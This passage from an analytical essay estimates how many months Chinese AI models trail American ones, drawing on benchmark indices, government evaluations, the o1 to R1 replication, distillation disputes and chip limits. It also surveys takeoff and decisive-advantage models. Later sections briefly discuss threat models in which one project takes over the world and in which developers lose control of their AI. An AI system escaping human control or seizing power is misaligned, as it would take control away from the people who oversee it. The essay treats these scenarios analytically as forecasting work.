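Eight cases are too few to separate seven features. Suppose that each feature is present in four of the cases and has nothing to do with the length of the lag. There are 70 ways to choose four cases out of eight. In two of them, the feature would divide the four shortest lags perfectly from the four longest, so the chance of a perfect but meaningless fit is 1 in 35. With seven unrelated features, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is:

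- 1 − (34/35)⁷ ≈ 18 percent

The real risk is higher, because an analyst can also choose which event to measure and whether a feature counts as present. The cases are also not independent. The United States led in five of the eight rows and the Soviet Union or Russia followed in four, so some of the patterns may reflect those two countries rather than technology in general. All eight followers succeeded, so the sample leaves out the slowest rivals.

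The cases are more useful for disproving rules than for establishing them, since one clear exception is enough to disprove a rule. The hydrogen bomb is an exception to the rule that having the leader's secret guarantees a quick match, and the transistor is an exception to the rule that secrecy prevents one. Several cases support the weaker claim that prior industry shortens the effort time, but nobody could use it to predict the next lag to within a year.

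## How far AI followers trail the leaders

In AI, testers can measure the lag directly. In the first half of 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones.

The leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Their closest foreign rivals are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters, while the American frontier models (the most capable ones at any date) are closed. Chinese models and open-weight models therefore trail the frontier by nearly the same time.

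Governments also test the models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills.

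| Estimate by | Follower | Period | Backward-looking gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 6 |
| UK AISI | Best open-weight models, hacking skills only | first half of 2026 | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
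| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems. No single benchmark works for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100 percent. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that psychologists developed for exams:

1. Collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks.
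2. Assume that each benchmark has an S-shaped curve, so that expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *d*))). Here *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how steeply scores rise with capability.
3. Find the values of *C*, *d* and *s* that best reproduce all the scores at once. A model doesn't have to take every test, just as two students can be compared after sitting different exams of known difficulty.
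4. For each day, take the follower's best model and find the last date when the leader's best model was no better. The time since that date is the lag.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. The best American score was about 150 after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and it rose to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind the American frontier.

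After a release like this, the lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases something better. An average over many days therefore tends to be longer than a lag measured on the day of a new release, which makes the Kimi K3 figure in the table look somewhat better than the averages. The longest gap in Epoch AI's record was 14 months, and it ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

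The four-month figure for open-weight models also depends on a generous rule. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the open model must score higher in the main estimate, the lag is six months. The longer figure fits the score gap better. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, which is about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024.

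CAISI uses a similar method but gives equal weight to five domains: hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

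DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some of them private. V4 Pro came within a few points of GPT-5.5 on public maths and science tests, but on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent.

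China usually looks closer to the US when the gap is expressed as a percentage rather than in time. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford's 2026 AI Index calls the gap "effectively closed", according to Tech Jacks Solutions. But a small percentage gap can correspond to many months of progress. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which scored only 5 percent higher on Epoch AI's index.

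### How far behind was Kimi K3?

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some Americans concluded that China had caught up in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) mainly cited K3's win over every American model in a test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that China had caught up, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

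scaling01 compared K3 with American models on several measures and got very different lags.

| Measure | Where K3 stood | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Web page design | Ahead of all American models | none |
| Artificial Analysis Index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Same index, from fitted trend lines | – | 6.1 |
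| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 |

More than half of the Artificial Analysis Index consists of short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, which Chinese companies are good at. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's index for general capability. If trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index in 2027 but never on Epoch AI's.

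Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also made K3 look stronger than it was. Of the 35 it published, 24 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's hacking skills in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the American models completed 28.5.

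A follower can be only a few months behind the leader and still be much weaker if the leader has just made a large advance. K3 did badly even though CAISI had just found that a weaker model, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking skills of an American model only four months older. American models had improved very quickly in those four months.

The forward-looking gap takes this advance into account. scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. K3's provisional score on Epoch AI's index was 155.5, and scaling01 estimated Mythos at 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so the missing 5.5 points would take nearly five months. Trend lines fitted to several models give slightly later dates:

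| Trend line | Date of matching Mythos | Months after April announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 |
| Best Chinese model from any company | 7 March 2027 | 11 |

These dates are imprecise because Anthropic published Mythos's score only on its own version of the index, and converting it gives a range from 158 to 166. If the true score is 158, Moonshot would match it about two and a half months sooner.

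### Models that outsiders can't test

All these estimates use release dates, but a company may have a model for some time before releasing it. The lag between finished models is:

- gap in completion = gap in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

If an American company tests a model for two months before releasing it, and a Chinese rival releases its own five months later after two weeks of testing, the rival finished its model six and a half months after the American company did. Companies rarely disclose these delays. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Counting from that date lengthens the Moonshot forecast to about ten months. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the lag.

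Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap between open and closed models. Closed companies sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers train harder for the public ones.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. They were the first widely available models trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later.

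OpenAI had disclosed that it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to reason before answering. But OpenAI did not publish its algorithm or training data, and users saw only summaries of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked and what kind of training it used, but had to work out its own method.

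It already had two important ingredients. One was V3, a strong general model that it finished in December 2024. The other was a cheap method of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published seven months before o1-preview appeared. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer is compared with the group:

- advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

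If 4 of 16 answers are right and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Right answers therefore get an advantage of about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes answers like the right ones more likely. Scoring answers against the group's average means DeepSeek doesn't have to run a second large model to judge each answer.

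DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that simple rewards were enough to train reasoning in maths and programming, where a computer can check the final answer or run the code. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any worked examples. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 on a few thousand readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. The paper also describes failures, including an attempt to reward each reasoning step separately.

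DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, slightly more than the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released the month before. On Epoch AI's index, however, R1 scored 139, between o1-mini at 137 and the full o1 at 143. DeepSeek did not come within a point of the full o1 on that index until an update in late May 2025, more than five months after o1's full release.

R1 also came much closer to GPT-5, released seven months later, on some tests than on others. CAISI (2025) found that R1 scored 87.5 percent on a broad knowledge test, while GPT-5 scored 89.8 percent. On real software problems, R1 scored 25 percent and GPT-5 scored 63 percent.

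The four-month lag therefore applies to a new training method and to problems whose answers are easy to check. DeepSeek could move quickly because it had a suitable model and had worked on reinforcement learning before o1. General Electric's experience with turbochargers similarly helped it copy Whittle's jet engine.

### Papers and open weights

American companies publish much less than they once did about how they train their best models, so Chinese companies now learn mainly from each other's papers. DeepSeek described its training method in a paper that anyone could read, including its American rivals.

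Followers also gain little from the leaders' open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index. That was below GPT-5, which came out two days later and scored 150, and below an open model Alibaba had released the month before, which scored 145. American open models were more useful to Chinese developers in earlier years. DeepSeek, for example, based some of its smaller reasoning models on Meta's Llama.

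### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers can train the weaker model to imitate the stronger model's answers, or use the stronger model to grade the weaker model's answers. Neither method requires access to the stronger model's weights.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. In talks in July,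 Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

The main disagreement is about how much distillation matters. According to Reuters, an unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic also blames distillation for China's rapid progress (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic can see suspicious use of its own models, but it also benefits if governments restrict its rivals.

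The documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how many months it saves. scaling01 looked for its effect on the pace of progress and found that Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis Index had risen faster than American companies' since about the autumn of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for well-known benchmarks or following directions the leader has already shown to work. scaling01 also looked at the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, but they may just have been lucky.

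Distillation can't fully explain how closely followers trail the leaders. K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5, too soon to have learned much from it. R1 is also a poor example of distilled reasoning, since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. However, OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that its web data contained text written by OpenAI's models.

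### Chips, staff and domestic work

Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. Chinese companies partly make up for this by using their computing power efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about an eighth of the computation that Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kimi scored higher, though it came out more than eight months later and could use methods discovered in the meantime. This efficiency suggests strong domestic research but doesn't prove it, because distillation also reduces the computation a developer needs.

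Chinese developers also rent computing power abroad. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 months or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence of how much foreign computing power speeds up a Chinese developer, although Moonshot may have based the estimate on a worst case. China's own chipmakers, which still lack EUV machines, would struggle to replace the lost computing power.

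Less is known about smuggled chips, returning staff and theft, because the people involved have reason to hide what they do. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working with Chinese companies. The case shows that theft happens, but files about hardware would not explain how a rival trained its models.

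tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. They want to know how quickly China would catch up if American companies slowed down. The more China depends on American models, the less it could advance without new ones to learn from.

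Events in late 2026 may help separate the two parts. New American rules limit Chinese access to overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder. Both measures are delaying Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The delay makes scaling01's December date for Z.ai look optimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months. If the lag grows that much in 2027, Chinese companies probably depended heavily on American chips and models. But it would be hard to tell whether chips or models mattered more, because the United States restricted both at about the same time.

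## Which features carry over to AI

AI shares most of the features that went with short lags in the past. Chinese companies are determined to catch up, and they work from the same published science as American ones. They already know how to build large models, and they can see what is possible from every new American model. The main feature that could lengthen the lag is AI's dependence on a bottleneck input, computing power.

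It is harder to judge whether tacit skill slows rivals in AI. Kokotajlo thinks AI progress depends heavily on rare, talented people talking face to face. If so, documents alone would not help a rival much. But DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning models in about four months, so skilled people elsewhere can evidently work out a good deal independently. Researchers who change employers also take their skill with them, as Gordon Teal did when he left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments.

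### Computing power as a bottleneck

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that scholars often compare advanced chips with plutonium and enriched uranium. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have member states regulate their own AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to outsiders. The comparison holds in one important way, since chips are physical objects that very few companies can make.

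But a follower in AI can rent chips in another country, whereas the Soviet Union could not have rented a plutonium plant. A follower can also smuggle chips or, as Moonshot has done, make up for some of the shortage with better algorithms. A country building a bomb has much less room to make do with less plutonium or enriched uranium.

A shortage of chips therefore slows a follower without stopping it. A country with half the plutonium it needs has no bomb, but a company with half the chips can train a weaker model, or the same model more slowly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model of AI competition in which research speeds up with the square root of computing power:

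- pace of research ∝ √(computing power)

If that is right, a follower with equally good AI models but a tenth of the leader's chips would do research about a third as fast.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that China's 7-nanometre chips were good enough and that electricity would become a tighter limit than chips. China had an advantage in electricity, because in ten years it had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Aschenbrenner now seems to have underrated chips, since Moonshot expects much slower releases if it loses the chips it rents abroad.

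### Stolen weights and stolen designs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Someone who steals the file has the finished product, whereas Soviet spies obtained only a description of the atomic bomb.

| What the follower obtained | What it still needed | Time until its own version worked |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the plutonium bomb, October 1945 | Uranium, reactors and a plutonium plant | 46 months |
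| Nene jet engines, December 1946 | A heat-resistant alloy and precise machining | 18 months |
| British magnetron, February 1943 | Workshops that could make similar tubes | about 6 weeks |
| Weights of an AI model | Suitable chips | probably days |

The last figure is an estimate, but open-weight models support it, because people can download them and run them the same day.

But stealing the weights would not make the thief the leader's equal. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model. The stolen model would also be out of date once the leader finished a better one. The thief could train the stolen model further, but it would not automatically learn how the leader had made it.

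Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research. A thief could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. He argues that the thief could even overtake the leader if it were less cautious. None of the eight older technologies could design its own successor, so this kind of theft has no historical precedent.

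The danger from theft still depends on how many chips the thief has. Under Gan's square-root assumption, a thief with the same model and a tenth of the leader's chips would overtake the leader only if the leader slowed to less than about a third of full speed. A leader might slow down that much to make its systems safe.

Aschenbrenner also warns about the theft of algorithms. He thought they could soon be worth as much to American companies as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Algorithms are harder to protect than weights because a researcher can remember the main idea. According to Hatz, Ord argues that key ideas would leak even from AI projects with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind.

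### A new model to study at every release

Public AI models are a little like captured hardware, except that the supply doesn't run out. The Soviet Union waited 26 months for a Nene engine to copy, but a rival developer can query a new AI model on the day it is released and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Each release also gives rivals a newer model to learn from, whereas a Soviet factory was still making copies of an early-1960s American chip in 1991.

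But a public model reveals less than a jet engine. Soviet engineers could take the Nene apart and measure every piece, while a user sees only a model's answers. The owner can also block suspicious users or keep its best model private.

Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point, keeping their discoveries to themselves while investors or governments fund them. Followers would then get neither new models nor new ideas from the leaders. As evidence that companies can afford this, Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that the AI company DeepMind had never made a profit. Training frontier models has become far more expensive since then, so a company that stopped selling access to its models would now need much more outside money.

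### A target that keeps moving

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly by matching a bomb from 1945, but an AI company that matches last year's best model is still a year behind. How much that matters depends on the task. A model that translates documents well enough will still do so after better models appear, but a model for breaking into computer networks may be useless against defenders who have a newer one.

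Gan's model shows why a follower might need much longer to catch up than its lag suggests. The follower advances through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader:

- follower's speed = *a* + *δG*

Here *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that spreading ideas close each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less left to learn from it. The time it needs to catch up is:

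- catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. This follower would take 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, while a follower with as much computing power as the leader would take only 4.4 months. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to the 81 percent, so neither number is a measurement. But the model does explain why two followers with the same six-month lag could take very different amounts of time to catch up.

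### What six months could be worth

Bostrom's example of a twelve-month takeoff and a six-month lead shows how a short lead could become decisive. The fast phase begins at what he calls the crossover, the point after which the AI system's improvement comes mainly from its own work.

| Month | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches human level | Six months away from human level |
| 6 | Two-thirds of the way to the crossover | Reaches human level |
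| 9 | Reaches the crossover | One-third of the way to the crossover |
| 12 | Reaches far superhuman ability | Two-thirds of the way to the crossover |
| 15 | Has been finished for three months | Reaches the crossover |

If the leader's lead is longer than the fast phase, the leader finishes before the rival's fast phase begins. If the lead were only two months, the rival would reach the crossover in month 11, a month before the leader finished. The American lead of roughly four to eight months would be enough if the fast phase lasted three months, but not if it lasted a year.

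Nobody knows whether such a phase will happen or how long it would last. Aschenbrenner argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Gan assumes an 18-month takeoff in which the second half of the progress takes about three months. Bostrom thinks a takeoff lasting months or years could involve one project or several at once, while one lasting decades would probably involve several.

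The example also assumes that the rival learns nothing extra from the leader. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, KatjaGrace (2014) points out that most of a project's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is therefore probably improving about as fast as the project, which makes it hard for one project to get far ahead early.

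In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave a small project with a modest share of world output. A team with a $1 billion budget would then produce about $10 trillion, or roughly a tenth of the world economy. The largest AI companies now spend far more than $1 billion, so they would need a smaller rise to reach the same share. Christiano agreed that very fast and unexpected progress could give one project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

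### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo's argument does not need a sudden takeoff. It starts from how quickly military technology went out of date in the industrial era. New kinds of warship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete within about a decade, and Kokotajlo thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and AI makes progress *k* times as fast, then:

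- lead needed = 30 years / *k*

By this rule, a lead of four to eight months would be enough only if progress were 45 to 90 times as fast as in the industrial era.

The 2019 essay also argued that one project could keep such a lead. AI would speed up research much more than leaks and spying, which depend on people and institutions. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy is much leakier than one company. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could take over the world at 30 percent or more, assuming progress sped up 10 to 100 times.

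A few months later Kokotajlo found a mistake in the part about keeping the lead. The essay had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time:

- lead in years = ideas withheld from the follower / ideas the follower gains per year

If a leader is withholding 100 ideas and its rival gains 100 a year, the lead is one year. If everyone becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 1,000 a year and the same 100 ideas give a lead of only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would have to withhold 1,000.

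However, the lead time needed for dominance also shrinks. A 30-year lead at 100 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 1,000 ideas a year both amount to 3,000 ideas. A speed-up therefore lets the leader collect these ideas sooner, but doesn't change how many it has to withhold.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years could probably get far enough ahead. If it withholds everything it discovers and its rival gets the other 70 percent, the rival falls behind by about five months every year. The company then has the lead it needs after about eight months if progress is 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, or after seven years if progress is only ten times as fast.

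Keeping every discovery secret for seven years looks very unlikely given how quickly AI companies have matched each other, though eight months is easier to imagine. The calculation favours the leader by assuming that nothing leaks and that the rival never makes the same discoveries, but it leaves out the possibility that the withheld ideas speed up the leader's own research.

### When a lead feeds itself

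Sytsma (2026) models this kind of feedback in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND. Two economies compete after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the model treats as AI that can do any work a human can. The leader has better technology and more hardware, and uses AI more widely. These gaps tend to close as knowledge spreads, but they can also widen each other, because wider use provides experience that improves the technology, which in turn encourages wider use.

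When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows even without an intelligence explosion if:

- *βρ* > *cd*

Here *β* is how strongly use improves technology, *ρ* is how strongly better technology increases use, and *c* and *d* are the rates at which the technology and usage gaps close on their own. Suppose *c* and *d* are both 0.2 a year, so *cd* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, the lead grows because their product, 0.81, is greater than *cd*. If both are 0.1, the lead fades because their product, 0.01, is less than *cd*.

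Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 46 percent of runs with a three-month head start and 62 percent of runs with a 24-month one.

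These percentages are not probabilities for the real world. Sytsma drew the strength of AI's self-improvement evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, and any value above zero makes the lead grow, so more than 60 percent of the runs were bound to end with a growing lead. Of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion.

The remaining 4 percent are more informative because they show another way a short lead can last. In nearly all of them, the leader spent its extra income on hardware that the follower could not match, so a shortage of chips protected the leader.

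The cause of the growing lead also affects whether a follower can respond. Sytsma tested moderately strong measures to slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, starting when the leader was five times richer. These measures prevented the 100-fold gap in 68 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 6 percent with one. The model leaves out alliances and the possibility that people lose control of AI.

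### Is AI a race?

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that being first usually matters little. Nobody won lasting power by being first with electricity or cars, and all developed countries now have both. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons, which a country either has or lacks, because a country two years behind would have only slightly worse AI.

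He makes an exception for a takeoff so fast that AI becomes vastly more capable overnight. He doubts this will happen, since computing power often limits progress. If it did, he expects the winner would lose control of its AI.

Russia and China took more than 30 years to fly a stealth aircraft, so the gap was larger than Alexander suggests when he writes that America's enemies had planes that were only slightly less stealthy. His broader point still holds, because stealth did not let the United States dominate a nuclear-armed Soviet Union.

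In the 1991 war against Iraq, the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, which Aschenbrenner attributes to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show that a technological lead can overcome nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome them, for example by finding submarines that are now too quiet to detect.

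His argument about safety is that a narrow lead could be dangerous even if it never became decisive in a war. A leader with a two-year lead could pause for six months to make its systems safer, while one with a two-month lead would probably feel it had to keep going.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid leap, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress. But rivals who saw a leap coming might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres, and they have more reason to do so the more valuable a lead in AI looks.

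A leader also has to be willing to use its advantage. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for 49 months but neither threatened nor attacked the Soviet Union, though some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted it to. Even an attack might have failed, because the United States had few bombs and the Soviet Union had survived enormous losses in the German invasion.

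### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Critics reviewed by Hatz object to comparing AI with nuclear technology. They argue that AI is general-purpose and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Many of these objections concern whether nuclear treaties could work for AI rather than how fast rivals catch up. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

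Two of the objections matter for replication lags. AI has many civilian uses, so customers help pay for a follower's research. Japanese chipmakers caught up with American ones with the help of such customers, which Soviet chipmakers lacked when they failed to catch up.

Because AI is hard to detect, a leader could also be unsure how far ahead it is. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be too large to hide. That is plausible for its data centres, but a better algorithm is much easier to conceal. American aircraft picked up fallout from the first Soviet atomic test within days, but an AI project that caught up in secret would leave no such trace.
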